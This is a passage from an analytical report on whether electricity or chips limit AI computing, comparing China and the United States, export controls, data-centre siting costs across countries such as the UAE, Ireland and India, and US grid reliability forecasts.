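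China's electricity is not always plentiful when demand is highest. In 2021 a coal shortage led many provinces to ration electricity, and in 2022 a drought cut Sichuan's hydropower and closed factories. Kalra and colleagues judge that supply has been less reliable in China than in the United States. The government is evidently worried too, since its plan sets a binding target to raise an index of supply adequacy above 1.1 by 2030. According to the plan, the index was below that level in 2025. The plan also calls for batteries and similar storage to grow from 136 to 300 GW.

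These admissions cast some doubt on a forecast by Goldman Sachs that China will have spare capacity equal to more than three times the world's entire data centre demand by 2030. As in the United States, power that is spare for most of the year may not be spare at peak demand. But China's computing centres used only about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, 1.6 per cent of national consumption, so even a much lower estimate of spare capacity would leave room for them.

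China's data centres are underused. A demand-side estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that only about 20 per cent of the country's installed AI chips are working at a given moment, with a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. This figure is uncertain because it rests on conversations and common opinion in the industry. But RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, also found that the state had allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently. China is building a national network to pool computing from public and private data centres, which could put some of the idle chips to use. If the 20 per cent figure is roughly right, using existing chips better would help Chinese AI more in the next year or two than building more power stations.

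Chinese data centres still get about 70 per cent of their electricity from coal, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Pochelyntsev cites. That is a problem for China's climate targets, but it hardly limits the country's computing.

### The division of the world's computing

The usual figures give the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent (sometimes 14). They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which listed every large cluster of AI chips it could find up to March 2025, multiplied the number of chips in each by the chip's advertised top speed, and added up the results by country.

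Their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing, so a single missing site could shift countries' shares. It showed China with 40 per cent at the start of 2022, but the compilers suspected this might result from limited data. They were more confident in the 2025 split because they could check it against other evidence. The figures assign machines to countries by location, so a cluster in Virginia counts as American even if a foreign company rents it.

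A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and production data to track the chips themselves. It found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024, then rose to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data cited in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage*. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, so its average chip had roughly half the computing power of the world average.

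The lag formula gives how far behind this leaves China. It multiplies the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, by nine months, Epoch AI's doubling time for the compute sold worldwide.

| Estimate | United States : China | Ratio | Doublings behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, March 2025 | 75 : 15 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 21 months |
| The same, with China at 14 per cent | 75 : 14 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 22 months |
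| Chips supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72 : 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 26 months |

Both methods may miss some of the chips Chinese companies use. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so if the customs method missed all of it, China's share would be closer to 13 per cent than 10. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Counting either the smuggled or the rented chips does not bring the ratio much below five.

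Yet the best Chinese models are much less than two years behind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the gap at about six months in early 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives some reasons why the gap in models is narrower than the gap in compute: a follower can copy what has worked, train on the answers of stronger models, or steal finished ones. This weakens the claim that power shortages endanger America's lead. If a country with a fifth or a seventh of the compute trails by only half a year, a 20 per cent shortfall caused by late substations should have a very small effect on who has the best model.

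Compute may matter more for how widely a country can sell and use its AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That is close to China's share of the chips, but lower prices in China explain some of the revenue gap, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

### Why China cannot simply make more chips

Since 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and it also restricts sales of the machines used to make them. China's main domestic supplier, Huawei, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028, because Nvidia is growing faster.

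Memory is currently the tightest limit. An AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* reports that Chinese factories could make enough processors for millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators a year, but that the domestic memory supplier's 2025 output would equip only about 250,000.

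Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 if Huawei relies on domestic supply. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a 99-fold gap in 2028, so Huawei's output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

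The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further, saying that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, because a company with about 4 per cent of Nvidia's output would easily overtake it by growing a hundredfold. Both sources still put Huawei far behind Nvidia, and Chinese companies repeatedly name the chip shortage as the greatest obstacle to their AI work, according to the Institute for Progress. Chips are therefore China's binding constraint.

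Chinese chips also have weaker software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that developers have built their tools around Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and that the equivalents for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers will probably keep preferring foreign chips for training when they can get them.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its policy on selling advanced chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began to consider licences for selling China the H200, a previous-generation Nvidia chip. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year.

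In November, by contrast, BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in data centres abroad, which they had used for some of their most advanced work. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

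ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total compute, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. If China lost that third all at once, the lag formula would put it about five months further behind. ChinaTalk's own model gives about six months. In that model, every tenth of the rented compute that the rule actually stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028.

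The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, the software that chooses which video a user sees next. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is probably the largest tenant in Johor, has an obvious use for such systems and might claim the exemption broadly. The rule also does not yet cover Chinese companies renting inside the United States. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what it will weigh.

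### How far cheap power can replace good chips

The Straits Times suggests that abundant electricity could let China use larger numbers of less efficient chips. Huawei already does this by linking hundreds of Ascend processors into a single system, which competes with Nvidia's racks but draws much more power.

Suppose a Chinese chip does one-third as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200 GPU. A 1 GW site in Texas runs about 347,000 GB200s. A site in Inner Mongolia using the Chinese chip would need 3 GW to do the same amount of computing. At full load, it would use 26.3 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 8.8 for the Texas site.

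The extra electricity is affordable. The American bill is about $480 million a year at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Houston price in Newkirk and colleagues' study. Xie puts the cost of Chinese solar power at about 2 cents and says that long-distance transmission can easily double it. At 4 cents, the Chinese bill is about $1.05 billion, or $570 million more. That difference is about 3 per cent of the value of the computing at either site, which would be about $18 billion a year at the market rent of $2.40 an hour for an H100. The true price of Chinese electricity is likely to be higher than 4 cents, because solar power alone would not run the site at night, but even at 8 cents the extra cost would be only about 9 per cent of the computing's value.

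One third is a slightly pessimistic estimate of the energy efficiency of today's Chinese chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at the Stargate site in Abilene, so Horinger uses roughly two and a half times as much power for the same work. If cooling and losses add 40 per cent and power costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, Horinger's electricity costs about $83 million a year, or 1.3 per cent of the $6.4 billion spent building the site.

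Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. If each Chinese chip in the example draws as much power as a GB200, the 3 GW site needs over a million of them to match Texas. With only 347,000, it can use just 1 GW and does a third of the Texas site's work, leaving the other 2 GW unused.

Using weak chips in bulk makes China's chip shortage worse. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system needs about twice as much silicon wafer and memory as Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Those are the two inputs China finds hardest to get, and cheap electricity does not increase the supply of either.

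Scarce chips have left Horinger with 7 per cent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2, although it is in one of the regions best supplied with electricity in the world. ChinaTalk's latest figures imply that Chinese companies have the equivalent of about six million H100s, including those they rent abroad. If each used as much power as Horinger's do, they would need about 18 GW at full load, a third of the growth in China's average electricity output in 2025.

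### Two views of who is ahead

Li and Chi compare the contest to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. They say America's shortest stave is electricity, which prevents the country from making full use of its better chips and models, while China benefits from cheaper power, cheaper inference and faster construction. Their main example is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators that began operating in the summer of 2026. The two reporters were told that it could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for tokens if it were used only for inference.

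The barrel is a good image for a binding constraint, but it applies equally to China, where the constraint is chips. A count of 100,000 accelerators is also a poor measure of computing power without the speed of each one. The cluster does show that Chinese companies can build and run large systems from domestic parts, which matters in the longer term. The Global Times is a state newspaper arguing for a position, and it gives little attention to export controls.

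Pochelyntsev argues more carefully in Beijing Review, another state publication, that success will depend on planning computing, generation and grids together. The evidence favours China on that point.

Xie, an independent economist in Shanghai, thinks AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, so the contest will be decided by the price of electricity, which he calls the main cost of running them. But chips currently cost about ten times as much as electricity. His argument might hold if accelerators became cheap and plentiful everywhere, but export controls are keeping them scarce in China, the country that would benefit most.

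The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. It expected China to trail the United States by three to six months through 2028. It agreed that China had a big energy advantage, but argued that the need for energy is "downstream" of the need for chips, and that the United States would probably find enough power for its chips by then.

The group started from the same shares of chips, 75 to 15, and asked how much of each country's share a single project could control. It assumed that China would merge most of its compute into one national project with 10 per cent of the world's total, while American compute would stay divided among competing companies, the largest with 15 to 20 per cent. The leading American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. At a doubling time of nine months, the lag formula converts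 that ratio to a lag of five to nine months. Since each side also steals or copies the other's methods, a forecast of three to six months is reasonable on those assumptions.

The group expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027, but so far the American share of new computing has risen. Its estimate of the gap between models has held up well. It was less sure about the 2030s. If the decisive advances in AI come then, it thinks China will be in a strong position, because by that time China may make large numbers of its own chips and its energy advantage will matter more.

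### If China had more chips

If China's chip supply increased greatly, its plentiful electricity would become an advantage almost immediately. A million H200s would need about 1.3 GW, at 1.31 kW each, the same as H100s. At its 2025 rate of construction, China adds power plants with a combined average output of 1.3 GW about every four days. An American company buying the same chips might wait years for a substation.

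The same holds on a much larger scale. The world's fleet of data centres needs 30 GW, and American data centres hold about 72 per cent of its computing power, which implies that they need nearly 22 GW. If China had as much computing power as America but used chips like Horinger's, it would need perhaps 55 GW, equal to the growth in its average electricity output in 2025. It would have to put the data centres where the power is and keep them supplied at peak demand, but no other country could take on such a load so quickly.

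China could get more chips through imports or domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Domestic memory production is growing too, though Epoch AI expects the performance of each chip to become the limit by 2028. Huawei proposes to address this by stacking circuits vertically to fit more into the same area, but the technique will not appear in an Ascend chip until 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls as loosely as it did in 2025, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

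Even with new sources of chips, China would need years to catch up. If American compute kept doubling every nine months and China's doubled every six, China would gain one doubling every 18 months and close a gap of 2.8 doublings in a little over four years. If power shortages lengthened the American doubling time to twelve months, China would need less than three years. American power shortages would therefore matter far more if China had enough chips. The Chinese government seems to be planning for that. Official projections have computing centres using about 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than four times as much as in 2025. If all the growth went to AI chips like Horinger's, the added electricity would power the equivalent of about 24 million H100s, four times as many as Chinese companies have now.

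## Which countries can power data centres soonest, and what hosting them brings

Most countries have neither AI companies as large as America's nor an AI chip industry like China's. They mostly compete to host data centres that foreign companies will own and fill with foreign chips, and a quick supply of power is one of the few things they can offer. The value of that offer depends on how much companies will pay to open sooner and on what the host country gets from the data centre once it is open.

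### What a year's delay costs a company

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compared ten countries using a financial model they built at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The countries are Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In the model, a large technology company builds the same 100-megawatt data centre on empty land in each country, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and pays for it out of its own profits.

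The model adds up twelve years of revenue and subtracts taxes and the costs of building, equipping, powering and staffing the site, including new chips every four years. It then adds a final value for the business, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before tax, interest and depreciation. It discounts future amounts at 6 per cent a year after inflation. The total, called life-cycle value, is about $10 billion for the American site. Each result is the average of a case where the company waits for a grid connection and one where it runs on small gas turbines or engines until the connection arrives.

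| Change at the American site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |
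| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

By these figures, a company should be willing to pay double the American price for electricity if that lets it open a year sooner.

Electricity has a modest effect because it costs little relative to revenue. A 100-megawatt site running at full power all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, which cost about $66 million at the model's price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and at that rate electricity costs less than 3 per cent of revenue. The share rises as the chips age and their rent falls, but it stays below 5 per cent under the model's main assumptions. It would be higher in Britain, where industrial electricity costs about three times as much.

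A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because the company postpones the income rather than losing it, and also postpones paying for the chips. At a 6 per cent discount rate, delaying $10 billion of value by a year reduces it by about $570 million, close to the model's figure of $543 million. The solar study by Newkirk and colleagues counted a late site's entire rent as lost, so the Carnegie estimate is more cautious. The Carnegie estimate also doesn't rise evenly with the length of the delay. Two separate six-month delays would cost $706 million, more than a single one-year delay, because the model discounts in whole years and a longer delay can push the purchase of chips into a later year.

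How the cost of delay compares with the cost of electricity depends heavily on revenue. The model assumes that a GB200 earns $10 an hour and is busy 70 per cent of the time. If revenue is 5 per cent higher, life-cycle value rises by about 8.5 per cent. Delay costs a fixed share of that value, while the electricity bill stays the same regardless of revenue. So if revenue were about 11 per cent lower than assumed, the site would be worth about $8.1 billion, and a year's delay would cost no more than a doubling of electricity prices.

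Rents could easily differ from the assumption by more than that. In May 2026 the lowest advertised price for a GB200 was $10.50 an hour, but large customers on long contracts pay less. Newkirk and colleagues used $2.40 an hour for an H100. A GB200 does about two and a half times as much computing, so at the same price per unit of computing it would rent for $6 an hour. At that rent the site would lose about two-thirds of its value, and a year's delay would cost less than $200 million. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a long way from the model's published sensitivity. Speed is worth more than cheap power only while AI computing is expensive. However, the model understates the cost of delay because it leaves out what an AI developer gains by using the extra year of computing to improve its models and win customers.

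### How long each country takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated each country's time to power. They excluded the time spent finding land and getting early permits, and assumed that a site would reach full capacity a year after its first chips started running. They also collected reports, mostly from the International Energy Agency, of how long data centres wait for a grid connection.

| Place | Approval to first operation | Reported wait for the grid |
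|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months | not given |
| United States | 24 months | 1 to 3 years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5 to 7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | not given |
| Germany | 42 months | up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | not in the model | up to 10 years |
| Kanto, the region around Tokyo | not in the model | over 5 years |
| Spain | not in the model | 3 to 5 years |
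| Italy and Malaysia | not in the model | under 3 years |

The estimates in the middle column are shorter than many grid waits because they include sites that start on their own power. The US estimate of 24 months is the average of 18 months for on-site power and 30 for the grid. These figures are based on 20 projects tracked by Epoch AI, which took 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. The researchers added five months to each figure, partly because queues have grown and partly because Epoch AI's data may over-represent unusually fast projects. They had far fewer examples from other countries and describe their confidence in those estimates as moderate to low.

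Some countries' delays have local causes. Frankfurt's data centres have already used up much of the area's grid capacity, and some developers are reportedly looking to Belgium instead. In South Korea, a transmission line from the east coast to the capital region was due in 2019 and is running eight years late.

The UAE ranks first, with a site worth 3.5 per cent more than the American one. The United States is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. The United States would rank first if its projects became nine months faster, and fifth if they became a year slower. Since a year's delay lowers the site's value by only about 5.5 per cent, Finland, Canada and India must all be within about 5.5 per cent of the United States.

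Those gaps are small compared with the uncertainty about revenue, which the model sets at the same level everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of chips in different countries. Most prices were within 10 per cent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. In the model, that much extra revenue would raise a site's value by nearly 40 per cent, probably enough to put South Korea first despite its 40-month wait. The prices apply only to inference, and South Korea's could fall as companies build more there. Even so, the leading countries are only a few per cent apart, which is too close to tell which is the best place to build.

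Waiting times also explain little of where AI data centres are today. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's most powerful AI computing and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Yet a site in Finland is worth nearly as much as one in Texas, and Germany's extra 18-month wait would cost less than 9 per cent of an American site's value. The companies with the money and the customers were American, and they built at home first. The European Commission wants "AI Gigafactories" that would each hold about 100,000 chips. It received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, when Abilene got its first Nvidia chips, but a year later nobody had begun to build one.

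Speed could matter more for the next round of sites, because a company choosing between two otherwise similar places will take the faster one. Governments can also speed up projects. Texas approved the gas turbines at Abilene 11 days after the application. France has arranged land permits for 12 sites in advance and found four more beside power stations, where it promises an almost immediate connection. Britain hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut the wait for a grid connection by up to five years.

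### The UAE

The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and data centres used about 3 of those, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The country's main AI project, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other foreign partners. At full load it would use nearly three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now. The full 5 GW plan would add a quarter to national consumption. The UAE does not have that much spare electricity, so it is building power plants to supply it.

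One project combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night from 2027. Its steady output is about a fifth of its panel capacity, close to Epoch AI's rule for solar-powered data centres. The project costs $6.1 billion, about a fifth of the $30 billion price of the Stargate cluster reported in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra is also due in 2027 and costs $980 million. The energy newsletter MEES reports that the plant will partly support the solar project, so together they may provide less than 2 GW of steady power.

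The state is involved at every stage. The utility TAQA owns the company building the gas plant, according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing*. TAQA has a 24-year contract to sell the plant's electricity to EWEC, the state power buyer. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. Officials can tell the utilities to serve AI first, whereas an American developer has to deal with many separate authorities.

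Kalra and colleagues warn that analysts who rely on market data can underestimate such governments, which will pay for projects that private investors would refuse. They also warn that official plans in the Gulf often serve to display ambition, citing Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city, whose expected cost grew to $1 trillion even as the government reduced its scope.

Construction of Stargate UAE began in mid-2025, and in October 2026 El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. If that capacity starts running by the end of the year, it will have taken about 18 months to build. That would support the model's estimate of 22 months, but that estimate was already based largely on this project, so there is still little evidence that the UAE can repeatedly build this quickly.

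Cheap energy does not seem to be the UAE's main attraction. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about the same in total there as in the United States, where energy was cheaper. It suggested that American companies might be interested in the UAE because of subsidies, or as a hedge against delays at home. The UAE's advantage is most likely to be in the time needed to connect to the grid, which the comparison left out.

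The Gulf could not host most of the world's AI. In 2023 its six monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than a fifth of the American total. Data centres drawing 50 GW all year would use 438 terawatt-hours, more than half of what the Gulf generated. The UAE also needed American permission to buy Nvidia's chips, and Reuters reports that in return the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites. The 2026 war has added another difficulty, and a long conflict drops the UAE to sixth place in the model's ranking.

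### Ireland

Ireland attracted data centres long before the AI boom, and its grid is now struggling to supply them. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports figures from the Irish energy regulator. Data centres of all kinds used 5 per cent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024. Contracts already in place could raise their share to 31 per cent by 2034.

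Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, forecast a worse strain on Ireland's grid. They divide a region's data centre demand by its generating capacity, and treat a result above 0.25 as a sign that the region may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times. In their forecast for 2030, Ireland comes close to 0.5, while Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.1. The forecast relies partly on a language model's reading of company reports, policy papers and news to predict where six large firms will build. The regulator's projection is probably the better guide because it uses signed contracts, but either result would be exceptional for a whole country.

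The regulator now requires each new data centre to provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power it asks to draw from the grid, and to add renewable supply. Grid operators must also consider whether the proposed site is in a congested area. In the Carnegie model, a company loses slightly less from a doubling in the cost of on-site turbines than from a three-month delay. A country could therefore ask developers to bring their own power plants and still be attractive if it connected them a few months sooner in exchange.

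Ireland's difficulty is partly due to its size. A cluster of large sites that would barely affect the Texan grid can take up capacity that a small country needs for homes, factories and electric cars. This has already happened in west London, where data centres contributed to a shortage so severe that some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection, according to a London Assembly report cited by Marciniak. Population growth and other electrical demand also contributed.

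### India and countries with weaker grids

Construction and labour cost much less in India than in the United States, but they are only a small part of the bill. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre, and their prices are about the same everywhere. Slow grid connections outweigh the savings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre waiting for the Indian grid takes 39 months to start running. Transmission lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. The American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site.

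If India could power data centres a year sooner, it would rise from fifth place to second. The government has instead offered foreign data centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save the owner of a 100-megawatt site over half a billion dollars. That saving is worth about as much to the owner as opening a year sooner, and might also lift India above the United States. But India would give up tax revenue, which is one of the main reasons to want data centres. Faster power connections would also help its other industries.

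Power only partly explains India's position. The government's AI programme had deployed about 38,000 GPUs or their equivalent by late 2025, according to the Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025). A single building at Abilene holds about 50,000 newer GPUs. Even if all the Indian programme's GPUs were H100s, they would need only about 50 megawatts, which is very little for a country that generated about 1,900 terawatt-hours in 2023. The programme's size must therefore depend mainly on money, chips and demand.

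The effect of electricity is harder to isolate in countries where the grid often fails. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists reliable power among the things a developing country needs to take part in AI, along with computing, fast internet, skills, data, finance and suitable regulation. A country with frequent blackouts is likely to lack several of these. Fixing its grid would remove one obstacle, but companies would still need a reason to send expensive chips there.

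### What a host gains, and what stays foreign

A country that cannot power data centres can still use AI, because its companies can rent computing power abroad. This works well for most commercial purposes. A bank, for example, gets the same answer from a model whether the server is in its own country or a neighbouring one. The case for domestic hosting is that the interests of the user and the supplier may diverge.

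The strongest part of that case is control in a crisis. A government that uses foreign data centres for military or intelligence work may lose access to them when it needs them most, and it cannot stockpile AI services as it can oil. Even a friendly supplier may have to ration computing if several governments face the same emergency and there isn't enough for all of them. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare such a country to an air force that depends on another nation's airfields. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects and makes no numerical forecast. In it, foreign computing lets a country's AI keep growing after its own electricity or chips run short, but a rival or supplier can take that growth away.

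China's position shows that the danger is real, since the American rule of November 2026 may cut off much of the computing China rents abroad.

Hosting also gives a government more power over the companies. It can tax a data centre, inspect it, require it to keep certain data in the country and press its owner to work with local firms. A company that has spent billions on a building has more reason to negotiate than one that serves customers from another continent. If AI shifts income from workers to companies, the taxes could become important, though a government that offers a tax holiday, as India's does, would give up much of this revenue.

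But hosting a data centre may give a country little control over AI. A foreign company usually owns and operates the site, and the chips come from foreign suppliers. The models running there need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a country that fell out with their provider would be left with an ageing version. If it could keep the site running without the owner's help, it would still be better off than if it had rented access abroad and lost it overnight.

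Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the possible influence of host countries to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that even a country with a few per cent of the world's computing could do damage by threatening to take it offline. The comparison overstates their influence, because oil in the ground keeps its value while a government withholds it, but chips lose theirs within a few years. The threat might also work only once, since a government that shut down foreign data centres would struggle to attract more.

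### When American companies build abroad

When power is short in the United States, American companies can keep growing by building abroad, because they already have the chips, models and customers. In 2024, early in the boom, IFP noted that Scala, an American-owned company, had proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil for AI work that it said the American grid could not power.

RAND warned in February 2025 that such moves could weaken the American advantage and make intellectual property theft more likely. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most valuable thing to steal because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Yusuf Mahmood, who co-wrote the RAND study, told the news site Transformer that weights would be significantly harder to protect abroad. His co-author Konstantin Pilz agreed, partly because American intelligence agencies are less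 able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. Their expert judgement is plausible, but it does not show how much the risk would increase.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies three other dangers. A host government, even a close ally, may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. It may gain influence over American decisions if moving the computing elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The site may also be vulnerable to physical attack. The paper, which Google's charitable arm helped to fund, concludes that none of these dangers necessarily rules out building abroad, and that the decision should depend on the country and the kind of work.

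A rough calculation compares the delay avoided by building abroad with the risk of theft. Suppose power shortages prevent the United States from building a tenth of its planned computing capacity, and its companies could build that tenth abroad. With computing doubling every ten months, building abroad would avoid a delay of about a month and a half. A rival that stole the best American model could gain about six months at once, if that is the size of the American lead. On these figures, building abroad is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a theft by less than about 25 percentage points.

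The acceptable risk is probably much smaller. China's lag in models is about a quarter of its lag in computing. If the same ratio applied here, a month and a half of computing would be worth about ten days of progress in models, and an extra 6 per cent chance of theft would cancel the benefit. These numbers cover only the race for the best model. Foreign data centres also let American companies serve more customers, which may be worth more to the economy than a ten-day lead in models.

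Companies can reduce the risk by choosing which work they send abroad. Moving ordinary customer requests abroad would free American power for training and for experiments with unreleased models. The foreign site would still need a copy of the model's weights, but a company could use older or smaller models there and keep its most valuable ones at home.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that the United States rely mainly on a coalition of democracies, with the Gulf in a smaller role. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and considerably more than China. But this total overstates how much the allies can help soon, because Germany, South Korea and Britain already use their electricity for other things. By the model's estimates, those three countries take 10 to 18 months longer than the United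 States to get a new data centre running, so an American company facing a two-year wait at home would gain no time by building there. Finland and Canada are better prospects because they have cheap power and cool climates, though Finland has transmission bottlenecks.

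## Outages, imported equipment and attack

A data centre that opens on time can still lose power. The grid may run short of generation on a very cold night, a fault on one line may disconnect dozens of sites, or an enemy may attack the building or the power plant that supplies it. Peacetime outages usually last hours or days, while delays in connecting to the grid last months or years, so outages would have to be very frequent to set a country's AI back as much, although in a war it could lose a site altogether.

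### Forecasts of shortage

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability rules for the grids of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) forecasts that summer peak demand across that area will rise by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centres. The previous edition forecast a rise of 132 GW.

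The 224 GW is an increase in demand, not a shortage, and it is much less than developers have requested. In Texas, NERC expects the summer peak to grow by about 59 GW by 2035, an eighth of what is now waiting in the state's queue. John Moura, NERC's director of reliability assessments, said his staff had counted considerably less than the full list of proposed projects, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* (2026).

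NERC compares demand with planned supply in 23 areas, and it found an elevated or high risk of shortages in 13 of them within five years. At least five, including PJM, MISO and ERCOT, reach high risk by 2030. "High risk" is less alarming than it sounds, because it means that an area's planned plants would miss its official reserve target, or that the area would probably have to cut customers off more often than about one day in ten years.

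NERC's 2025 assessment uses plans from July 2025 and leaves out most of the plants that regulators have since fast-tracked. PJM and ERCOT have also revised their demand forecasts because some large projects have slowed or failed to appear. *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) recalculated the risk with more of the likely new plants and more imports between regions, and found it less severe. It still lists slow connections for power plants and too few transmission lines between regions among the main dangers.

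NERC's seasonal outlooks are less alarming because they assess whether existing plants can meet demand over the next few months. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC's November 2026 winter outlook put no region at high risk. Quebec, Canada's Maritime provinces and parts of the American Southeast were at elevated risk. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that the main worry is a severe cold spell in which pipelines or transmission lines can't deliver enough fuel or electricity.

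The summer outlook had improved too. The number of areas at elevated risk fell from six to three after the grid added more than 58 GW of capacity in a year, according to National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026). New supply has so far kept up with demand. NERC's long-term warning is mostly about 2028 and later.

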